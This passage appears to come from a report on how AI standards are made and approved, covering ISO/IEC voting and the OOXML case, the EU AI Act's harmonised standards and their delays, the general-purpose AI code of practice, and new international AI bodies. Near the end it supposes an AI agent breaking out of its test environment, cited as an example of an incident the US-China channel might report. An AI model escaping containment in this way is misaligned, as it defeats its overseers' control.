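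Enough countries changed their votes for OOXML to pass. P-members now favoured it by 24 to 8, or 75 per cent, and all countries together favoured it by 61 to 10, with 14 per cent against. If only P-members had voted, the eight negative votes would have been exactly a quarter of the total, and one more country switching to no would have blocked the standard. Because other countries' votes also counted, opponents needed three more P-members to switch.

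Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, partly over the handling of the Geneva meeting. The appeals delayed publication, but in August 2008 the technical management boards of ISO and IEC declined to take them further. ISO and IEC published the standard that November.

#### Allegations of packing

Critics accused Microsoft of filling national committees with its business partners. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before its vote in August 2007, and the committee backed OOXML. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining and voting yes, and said this had broken its policy. The Swedish standards institute then annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

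Norway's standards body switched its vote from no to yes in 2008, and the chair of the Norwegian committee protested to ISO that about 80 per cent of his members had opposed the change. The vote stood because ISO and IEC count the vote a national body sends them and let that body decide how to reach it.

About ten countries also became P-members of JTC 1 in the weeks before the first ballot, and most of them voted yes. Their approvals then counted toward the two-thirds test, where OOXML was weakest. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not prove that Microsoft recruited them. A country with an interest in office software had a legitimate reason to want a full vote. Opponents of OOXML, including IBM, also lobbied national bodies hard.

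The Swedish case is the strongest evidence of packing, because Microsoft admitted part of it, but it did not lead to an approval. The first ballot failed despite the new P-members. Seven more P-members voted yes in 2008 than in 2007, which could be due to the changes to the text, the lobbying or both, and the vote counts cannot separate the two. The counts do show how much a late change of membership can matter when a result is close.

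A country can still become a P-member at any time, even just before a ballot, but it now has more to lose if it neglects the work afterwards. A P-member that fails to vote in one of the main ballots, and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks, becomes an observer. After the first OOXML ballot, the subcommittee for document formats struggled to complete its other ballots because several new members did not vote.

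ISO and IEC have also replaced the fast track. Under the new adoption process, two thirds of the P-members voting must first agree to consider the outside text, which then goes to an enquiry ballot with the usual two tests. If the text fails, or passes but needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends. The text can then continue only through normal drafting, and only if its sponsor chose that option at the start. An unsuccessful text can therefore no longer be amended at one meeting and put back to the same voters a month later, as OOXML was. An association of AI developers that wanted ISO and IEC to adopt its own testing method would need to submit the method in nearly final form.

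### How the other bodies vote

The other organisations that write AI standards have different approval thresholds, so a text can fail in one body with support that would be enough to pass it in another.

| Body and procedure | Who votes | What stops a text |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies, one vote each | Negative votes from more than a quarter of all voters or more than a third of voting P-members |
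| CEN-CENELEC, European standards | National bodies, weighted by the size of the country | A few large countries or many small ones |
| ETSI, technical specifications | Members, weighted mainly by turnover for companies | More than 29 per cent of the weighted votes, if the committee has to vote |
| IEEE | Individuals or organisations in a ballot group | Negative votes from more than a quarter, too few returned ballots or too many abstentions |
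| ITU-T, traditional approval | States | One state |
| ITU-T, alternative approval | States, after companies have commented | Two states at the deciding meeting |

CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in the final ballot. On the scale they used for many years, Germany, France and Italy had 29 votes each and Malta had 3, and a draft needed 71 per cent of the weighted votes cast. The details have since changed, but a few large countries can still block a text that most members support. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed standards for the AI Act to skip the final ballot if they passed the enquiry vote.

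ETSI's company members can vote directly. Its committees normally approve technical specifications by consensus, but if they vote, a specification needs 71 per cent of the weighted votes. A large company has more votes than a small one, and a corporate group can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries. For a full European standard, ETSI sends the text to the national bodies instead. Under a 2022 EU law, only the national bodies of EU and EEA countries can make the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission. The Commission mainly had ETSI in mind, because companies from outside Europe vote there.

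In IEEE, people or organisations interested in a project join a ballot group. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30 per cent of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. A standard can therefore fail because too few members respond. If 11 members of a group of 40 don't return a ballot, the vote is invalid even if the other 29 approve. In ISO and IEC, a country that doesn't vote only makes the electorate smaller. IEEE also limits how much of a ballot group can come from one category of interest, such as producers, which makes it harder for one side to pack the group.

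ITU-T comes closest to giving every state a formal veto. It uses its traditional approval process for texts with regulatory or policy implications. At least 70 per cent of the states that reply to a consultation must first agree that the responsible study group may consider the text for approval. Any one state's delegation can then block the text by opposing it at the study group's meeting. Supporters can take the text to ITU-T's assembly, which meets every four years. States may vote there, but the assembly also tries to avoid votes.

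ITU-T approves purely technical texts through a faster, alternative process. If nobody raises a substantial comment during a four-week review, the text passes without a meeting. If a dispute reaches the study group, it takes two opposing states to block the text. A state can also argue that the text has policy implications and belongs in the traditional process.

The more an AI standard restricted, the harder it would be to pass in ITU-T. States could probably treat a common format for reporting test results as technical. A limit on how much help a model may give with making a weapon would clearly have policy implications, so any state could block it. A government that wanted such a limit would have a better chance in SC 42, where it could pass with 12 of 49 votes against it.

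### Why one objector can matter more before the ballot

An objector in SC 42 has one of 49 votes in the ballot, but it can often get a sentence changed without allies while the committee is still drafting. The committee has to answer the objector's comments and try to resolve sustained opposition, which takes time. After an inconclusive meeting, the committee may take up to 12 weeks to issue a revised draft. Countries then have at least 8 weeks to comment, and the committee manager has up to 4 more to compile the replies. One extra round can therefore take 24 weeks out of a limit of about 156, so a working group with a deadline may prefer to change the sentence.

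Suppose a draft standard on red teaming says that a laboratory "shall" report the most harmful answer it obtained from a model. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. One delegation objects that publishing such answers would help attackers. The group could meet the objection and keep the requirement by having laboratories report the answer confidentially. But changing "shall" to "should" would be quicker, and the objector might accept that at once. A laboratory could then leave out its most harmful answer and still conform to the standard.

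An objection can carry more weight from one country than from another, because the chair has to judge whether opposition comes from an important part of the interests concerned. Many of the most advanced AI developers are American, so a chair could reasonably treat sustained American opposition to a test method for advanced models as important. The method would have little value if those developers refused to use it. A country without any large developer has the same vote in the ballot but would find it harder to hold up a draft.

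Negotiation is also harder for outsiders to follow than a vote. Every national body can see the result of a ballot, but the Directives bar journalists from committee and working group meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on the positions that others took. Readers of a published standard usually cannot find out who asked for a sentence to be weakened.

#### The case for seeking consensus

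There are good reasons to resolve objections rather than outvote them. ISO and IEC cannot make anyone use a standard, so outvoting the firms and governments expected to apply it may achieve very little. An objector may also have noticed a mistake. If 30 delegations support a benchmark and one points out that developers could train their models on its questions, the committee should fix the benchmark regardless of the vote count.

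Consensus also gives some protection against packing a committee with new members. They can quickly change a vote count, but they cannot so easily answer a technical objection that has been on record for a year. OOXML skipped the committee stage, where countries normally work through their differences before voting. Countries had to do most of that work in a five-day meeting after the first ballot, and the result remained bitterly disputed.

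This case is strongest for test methods, where the parties usually share an aim and more discussion can improve the answer. It is weaker for limits, because a developer that would have to withdraw a product and a government that fears an attack may understand each other and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If the committee requires consensus, the side that prefers no limit gets its way by continuing to object. The sardines case showed that trade law does not require consensus.

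If SC 42's leaders have tried to resolve a lone member's objection and most members still support the text, they can record the opposition and send the draft to a ballot. If every P-member voted, the objector would need at least a dozen allies to block it. Chairs may still hesitate to hold a ballot over a large country's objection, because a standard that passes without that country's support may go unused there.

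## How a European standard gains legal force, and who can refuse it

A standard that passes its ballot is still voluntary. It can gain legal force under the EU's AI Act only if the European Commission requested it and then cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can therefore keep a standard out of EU law even if every national body voted for it.

Since 1985, legislators have set broad requirements in much of the EU's product law, and standards organisations have supplied the technical detail. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. For example, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must ensure that the system has an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act gives no figure, so a provider can either decide for itself what level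 is appropriate and defend that decision to the authorities, or follow a harmonised standard.

If the Commission has cited that standard, the provider gains a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law.

| Step | Who decides | Who else can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
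| Request | European Commission | A qualified majority of member states |
| Acceptance | CEN and CENELEC | Nobody |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Experts and national bodies that keep objecting |
| Public enquiry and final vote | National bodies | A blocking minority of them |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | Member states and the European Parliament can object, but the Commission rules on the objection |

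### The request and its acceptance

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. In June 2025 it replaced that request (M/593) with M/613, which follows the final wording of the Act. M/613, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging (automatic record-keeping), transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking a system against the requirements).

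The request also requires the drafters to treat risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and allows them to build on an ISO or IEC standard only if it is compatible with the Act. But it leaves providers to choose, declare and measure their own accuracy levels, as they must. The drafters have to supply ways of measuring accuracy against defined levels only "where justified".

The Commission must consult a committee of member states before it adopts a request. Fifteen of the 27 states can stop the request there if they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The committee supported M/613.

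CEN and CENELEC may then refuse the request, because they are private organisations and the Commission cannot order them to write a standard. They therefore have a formal veto over the harmonised standard, but not over the law. They accepted M/593 in 2023 and have continued the work under its successor, M/613, which would have lapsed if they had refused it.

#### The 2022 amendment

Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's regulation on standardisation, only the national standards bodies of EU and EEA countries can make three decisions within the European standardisation organisations. They decide whether to accept a Commission request for standards, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

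The reason was that companies vote in ETSI. The Commission objected that some multinationals had more votes there than all the organisations representing civil society, and it did not want companies from outside Europe to decide the content of standards that support EU law.

The amendment changed less in CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already voted. Its main effect there is to exclude five of the 34 member countries (the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia) from these three decisions. British experts can still help JTC 21 draft a standard, but the British national body has no say in whether CEN adopts it. The amendment does not stop an American developer from joining the German or Irish committee through a subsidiary.

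ETSI has only a minor role in the AI standards. The Commission addressed both requests to CEN and CENELEC alone, and asked them to take ETSI's work into account, especially on cybersecurity.

### Drafting under the Commission's eye

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or draft.

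Commission officials have considerable influence because the committee's members know that the Commission will later decide whether to cite the standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They criticised the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. An expert could ignore these comments, but the committee might then spend years on a standard that gives nobody a presumption of conformity.

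The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the law and meets the Act's requirements. In practice, it is hard to separate technical choices from compliance with the Act. If a draft on robustness told providers to test a system against ten kinds of corrupted input, and Commission officials thought ten were too few, they could say the draft failed to meet the Act even if the drafters considered the number a technical choice. The Commission's view would prevail because it controls citation.

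When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. This public enquiry lets people outside JTC 21 look for mistakes. Normally the committee then works through the comments, and the national bodies hold a final vote on the revised text.

### Assessment and citation

The Commission checks a finished standard against its request and the AI Act. Its checklist requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that other people can reproduce. Officials also look for passages that reinterpret the law. In other fields, the Commission has often relied on outside consultants for this check, and standards they reviewed commonly failed or needed further revision. For the AI Act, it uses its own staff.

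The Commission has legal reasons to be strict about the standards it cites. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over stone supplied for a building in Dublin, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Court justified this partly by the Commission's detailed monitoring of the standards organisations. If the Commission cited a poor standard without checking it properly, it would give legal effect to a private committee's mistake.

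The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act treat risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which includes anything that might keep an organisation from meeting its objectives. The Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. A bank could run its ISO/IEC 42001 system well and still concentrate on the risk that its credit-scoring software loses money, rather than the risk that it unfairly rejects applicants.

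JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, so the Commission took about three months to cite it.

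The citation covers only Article 17. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. An annex in each harmonised standard lists which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed there.

#### Objections by member states and Parliament

Any member state, or the European Parliament, can formally object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction might remove the presumption of conformity for one clause.

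One government that thinks a standard is too weak can therefore force the Commission to answer its objection, but it cannot remove the standard by itself. It has more influence if other governments agree, because the Commission has to put its decision on a cited standard to the committee of member states, where a qualified majority can reject the decision.

### Common specifications: the Commission's alternative

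If CEN and CENELEC do not produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, calls these rules common specifications. The Commission may issue them only if it has first requested a harmonised standard and the standards organisations refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that did not comply with the request or did not adequately address fundamental rights. It also may not issue them if it has already cited a suitable standard or expects to cite one within a reasonable time.

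Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are harder to depart from because a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The committee of member states can block them, but a blocking minority in CEN cannot, because the national standards bodies have no vote on them.

The EU already uses common specifications for some medical devices. In 2022 the Commission issued a set with minimum performance levels for laboratory tests that detect HIV and other serious infections. So common specifications can contain the kind of limit that AI standards lack.

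Some academics want the Commission to use this power more. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises an argument by Yeung and Shaw that well-resourced companies can shape standards in their own commercial interest. Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission take over, using common specifications, wherever a digital standard is politically contentious. They have a good case when the standard sets limits, such as how many wrongful rejections a recruitment tool may produce, because the Commission answers to an elected parliament, but it would still depend on the companies' engineers for test methods.

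In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act and might fill gaps with guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. As long as the Commission is reluctant to issue common specifications, the threat of them puts little pressure on JTC 21 to finish.

### How JTC 21 fell behind

M/593 set CEN and CENELEC a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024 they were telling the Commission about significant delays, and they missed the deadline. The Commission then adopted M/613, which set a new deadline only ten weeks later, on 31 August 2025, and they missed that too.

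A few weeks later JTC 21's secretariat told officials from the member states that it projected delivery of the first standards in the second half of 2026 (slides in Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). It attributed the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to build consensus, and the many experts who had joined with no experience of drafting standards.

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. In another article, he adds that the EU had asked for standards in areas with no established practice yet. Standards in other fields can also be late, and he notes that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

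Delay matters more for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one, because companies have to obey the law whether or not the standard is ready. Smith gives the example of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until a harmonised standard arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, because they could not assess their own products without the standard.

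AI companies had the same worry. Kilian (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimated that they would have about six months to apply the AI standards and would need at least twelve. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI industry association and runs a company that tests AI systems, so he speaks for firms that would benefit from more time. But the standards were later delayed, and on the secretariat's own projection, most companies would have had no time to apply them before the duties began in August 2026.

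#### The October 2025 decision

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, froze new AI projects, except those the Commission had requested, until the requested standards had completed their public enquiry. In mid-October the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a final vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

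Several leaders of the affected projects protested within days. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected to handpicked experts completing the drafts, arguing that this broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, also reports that committee members had warned of serious unintended consequences.

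CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). They said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

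This defence is convincing about the national bodies, because they kept their vote at the enquiry stage and a blocking minority could still reject a draft. The experts in the working groups lost more, because they had been negotiating the text line by line and, on these six drafts, would now comment on a text that a smaller group had finished.

The treatment of comments is harder to defend, because when CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition of the standard. Suppose a national body likes a draft on human oversight except for one clause, which would let a provider count an untrained employee as the overseer. Under the normal procedure, it could vote yes and expect the committee to consider fixing the clause before the final vote. Under the exceptional procedure, it has to either vote no, perhaps delaying a standard it mostly supports,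 or accept the clause for now. If the Commission then cited the standard without a restriction, providers that used the clause would have the presumption of conformity until a new edition replaced the standard.

#### What was ready by the end of 2026

The boards had wanted the standards by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 met that target, but that is little evidence of whether the small drafting group worked, because the working group responsible had already agreed the text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. Even though the agreement was unanimous, citation took exactly another year.

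The other subjects were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on the subject most central to safety, only went to public enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were also still drafts in July. The logging draft had earlier covered transparency and human oversight, but its new title omits both, so JTC 21 appears to have moved them elsewhere.

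The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard for the Act and describes the rest as under development. Arthur Cox was still reporting the citation of EN 18286 as news in early December. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if JTC 21 has not finished by then. The member states would then vote on the request again, and CEN and CENELEC would have another chance to refuse it.

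### How the delay changed the law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
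| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble lists late standards, missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the change. The heads of more than 40 European firms had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. JTC 21's delay gave supporters of a postponement an argument that was hard to rebut, because the EU had promised companies a technical route to compliance and had not provided one.

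Ordinary disagreements in JTC 21, a technical committee, helped to postpone the AI Act's legal protections by a year or more, although nobody there had the power to suspend the Act and there is no evidence that anyone delayed a standard for that purpose. A company that opposed the law could see an advantage in such delays. It could contribute to them without a blocking minority by raising enough objections to keep a working group busy.

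The legislators partly closed this route. The Commission had proposed to start the duties some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. The duties will now apply even if JTC 21 has produced nothing more, unless the legislators agree to another postponement, which they may find harder to refuse after agreeing to the first.

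They have also given the standards organisations more work. The preamble asks the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, such as those on medical devices. The new standards are meant to build on the harmonised AI standards, most of which do not yet exist.

### General-purpose models: a code in place of a standard

None of the standards in M/613 is for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act has imposed separate duties on developers of these models since August 2025. Harmonised standards could also cover these duties, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the Parliament's briefing. Without a request, CEN and CENELEC can write a voluntary standard for these models but not a harmonised one.

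The Commission has relied on a code of practice instead. Its AI Office began organising the drafting in September 2024. It appointed thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, to chair the working groups and write the text. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and public bodies commented on three drafts. Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access.

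The chairs decided which comments to accept and the participants did not vote, so no country or company could block a sentence by continuing to object. The drafting was also much quicker than JTC 21's. The chairs missed their May 2025 deadline but finished in July, ten months after they began. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, confirmed that the code was an adequate way for developers to show they comply with the Act.

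The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It requires developers to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

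A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. But the code would have been of little use if most of the leading developers had refused, and the chairs had to consider that when deciding how much to ask for.

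The code also has less legal force than a cited standard. Developers may use it to show compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. The AI Act originally let the Commission give an approved code general validity throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval.

A request for harmonised standards would give developers more legal certainty, but a slow committee would write the text, and the national bodies would get a vote that they did not have on the code. The Commission has so far avoided the delay and the vote by not making a request. Without one, however, it cannot write binding detail itself, because under Article 41 it can issue common specifications for general-purpose models only after it has asked for a standard.

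## New AI bodies formed by governments and companies

The EU's code of practice let the Commission avoid a slow committee and a ballot of the national bodies. Other governments and the largest AI developers have also started to work outside the established standards organisations. Governments have founded a treaty organisation in Shanghai, a network of testing institutes, a UN science panel and a US-China dialogue. Companies have signed or planned several agreements. None of these can yet force a developer to keep a model within a safety limit. But they could affect what the older organisations publish, because the participants include countries that vote in ISO and IEC and companies whose engineers write the draft standards.

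### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania.

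By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and said China was the first to ratify the agreement establishing it, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia has also accepted the agreement. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian accounting site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's own decree.

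Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the state news agency's summary of the agreement, covers WAICO's status, seat and aims but not how its members vote. If decisions require unanimity, each of the 38 members has a formal veto. If they require a two-thirds majority of members, 13 can block a decision, and if they require a simple majority, 19 can. China is the depositary, so it keeps the original agreement and records which states have joined, but that role does not normally carry an extra vote.

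WAICO's aims are broad. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider cooperation under the UN Charter and better access to AI technologies and services. Клерк.ру adds that WAICO will help countries coordinate national strategies and run joint research. In November the Chinese foreign ministry was still working to get the organisation running, and said it would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries.

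WAICO could influence standards without the power to issue them. For example, it could train health officials from all its members to check medical AI using a procedure that Chinese institutes wrote. If those officials later required the procedure in their hospitals' tenders, suppliers would have to follow it. *Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times, similarly argues that the organisation does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI.

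China and WAICO's 37 other members could also vote together in ISO and IEC, where China would need at least a dozen allies to block an SC 42 draft in a full ballot. If all 38 opposed a draft and gave technical reasons, its supporters would need 114 approvals, three for each negative vote, to keep the negative votes to a quarter of the total. If only 20 did, supporters would need 60 approvals, about as many as OOXML received when it passed in 2008.

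WAICO's members could vote together, but nothing in its stated aims commits them to do so, and Brazil or Malaysia may want something different from a test method than China does. Some smaller members may also lack voting membership in ISO or IEC. Still, regular meetings would make it easier for China to find allies.

### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, have an international network that began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

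The network's founding document is a short mission statement in which members agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help more countries take part. It sets no voting rule. A member that objects to a planned joint test can stay out while the others go ahead, so no member has a formal veto. The network has no authority over developers or standards bodies.

It has produced more technical work than the other new government bodies. In the first joint exercise, in late 2024, testers from Singapore, the UK and the US examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a text they provided. They wanted to learn how different institutes could run the same tests and get comparable results.

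Singapore led a second exercise on whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Both people and another language model graded the answers, and their grades sometimes differed. A laboratory that relied on automatic grading alone could therefore report a safeguard as stronger or weaker than it was.

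A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. Because methods for testing agents were new, the institutes focused more on problems in running the tests than on how well each model did.

SC 42 needs this kind of experience because the institutes have already had to decide questions that a red-teaming standard must settle, such as who grades the answers. The network has no vote in SC 42, but its members' experts can join through their national bodies, and those who have tried a method in ten languages are well placed to defend it. Singapore did much of the network's work on testing generative AI before proposing ISO/IEC 42119-8 on the same subject.

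The first two exercises reveal less about the most dangerous capabilities, because they used models that anyone could download and neither tested whether the models could help with weapons. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation, which the network cannot provide.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from the month before, limited both to the non-military domain, so they will not write rules for autonomous weapons.

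The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appoints members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The panel publishes a yearly report that may inform policy but may not prescribe it. For instance, the panel could conclude that current models give real help to people making pathogens, but not tell governments how much help to permit.

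Every UN member state can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as can companies and other organisations. Its founders scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs rather than a binding text that a state might need to block. Co-chairs who want the summary to be useful will still avoid presenting a view as unanimous if several large states rejected it.

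The United States tried to stop the panel, but in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Unlike the Security Council, the General Assembly gives no state a veto. The panel can work without American approval, but it cannot require American developers to answer its questions, so its report will depend on what they choose to publish or share.

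### The US-China dialogue

The US government announced on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government's statement the next day called it the China-US AI Dialogue. A commentary in The Business Times describes the dialogue as a practical effort to put guardrails on a worsening contest over technology. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

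A dialogue between two governments needs no voting rule, because each has a formal veto over any joint result. The September announcement gave the dialogue no role in writing standards, and a channel for incidents may never need such a role.

The channel could still make a standard easier to write, because officials would have to decide which events to report through it. They might agree, for example, that an AI agent breaking out of its test environment counts as an incident even if it does no damage. If American and Chinese experts then proposed the same definition in SC 42, the two countries with the most advanced developers would be unlikely to object. The proposal would still need approval from the other P-members, some of whom might resent having had no part in writing it.

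### Absent states and international authority

No government body has both broad membership and the active support of the two leading AI powers.

| Body | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Absent | Founder and host | Absent; China has reportedly invited the Commission |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Absent at its founding | Member |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its members | Supports the UN's role | Member states take part in the General Assembly |
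| US-China dialogue | Party | Party | Absent |

WAICO and the network of institutes hardly overlap. Kenya, a founder of the network, is also among WAICO's first signatories, according to 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. None of the network's other founders is among the 37 WAICO signatories named in news reports and official notices. India belongs to neither. Because Kenya belongs to both, its officials could get two sets of advice on how to test the same model, one from institutes that work closely with American developers and one from an organisation based in Shanghai.

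China may be trying to close this gap. Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* cites a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur that Beijing invited the European Commission to join WAICO, and that the Commission told national experts about the offer. The EU has already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. If the Commission joined WAICO, China could no longer be accused of building a club only for developing countries, but the United States would still be outside.

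In deciding whether a standards body is international, trade law gives more weight to whether countries can join than to whether they have joined. The body must be open to every WTO member and have recognised activities in standardisation. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on American labels for "dolphin-safe" tuna. Mexico wanted the United States to follow the definition in a regional agreement on dolphin protection. The Appellate Body held that this definition was not an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation, which the existing parties had to approve unanimously.

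A similar test would probably exclude the US-China dialogue and any network whose members choose whom to admit. WAICO might eventually pass, even without any G7 members, if any state could join on equal terms and it began to publish standards. China's foreign ministry has invited more countries to join. If WAICO passed, a founding member could argue in a trade dispute that a stricter American or European rule for AI products departed from WAICO's standard. The argument would face the same obstacles as any WTO case about AI, including the lack of a working Appellate Body.

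Legal status would not make an absent government cooperate, though. If WAICO published a method for testing models before release, it would still need a developer to provide a model. Most of the leading developers are American, and neither the US government nor their main European customers belong to WAICO. The network of institutes does include the United States and the UK, but no one in it can ask a Chinese developer for a model on behalf of the Chinese state.

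UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports both the UN bodies and WAICO. At the Shanghai conference, he warned against leaving AI to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His fairness argument is strong because people everywhere bear the risks. But a seat on one of these bodies gives a small state little control over a model that a company keeps on its own servers in another country.

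### What companies have signed and what they have planned

Company bodies have fewer members and move faster. But some of the best-known do not exist yet, and press reports often fail to distinguish signed commitments from plans.

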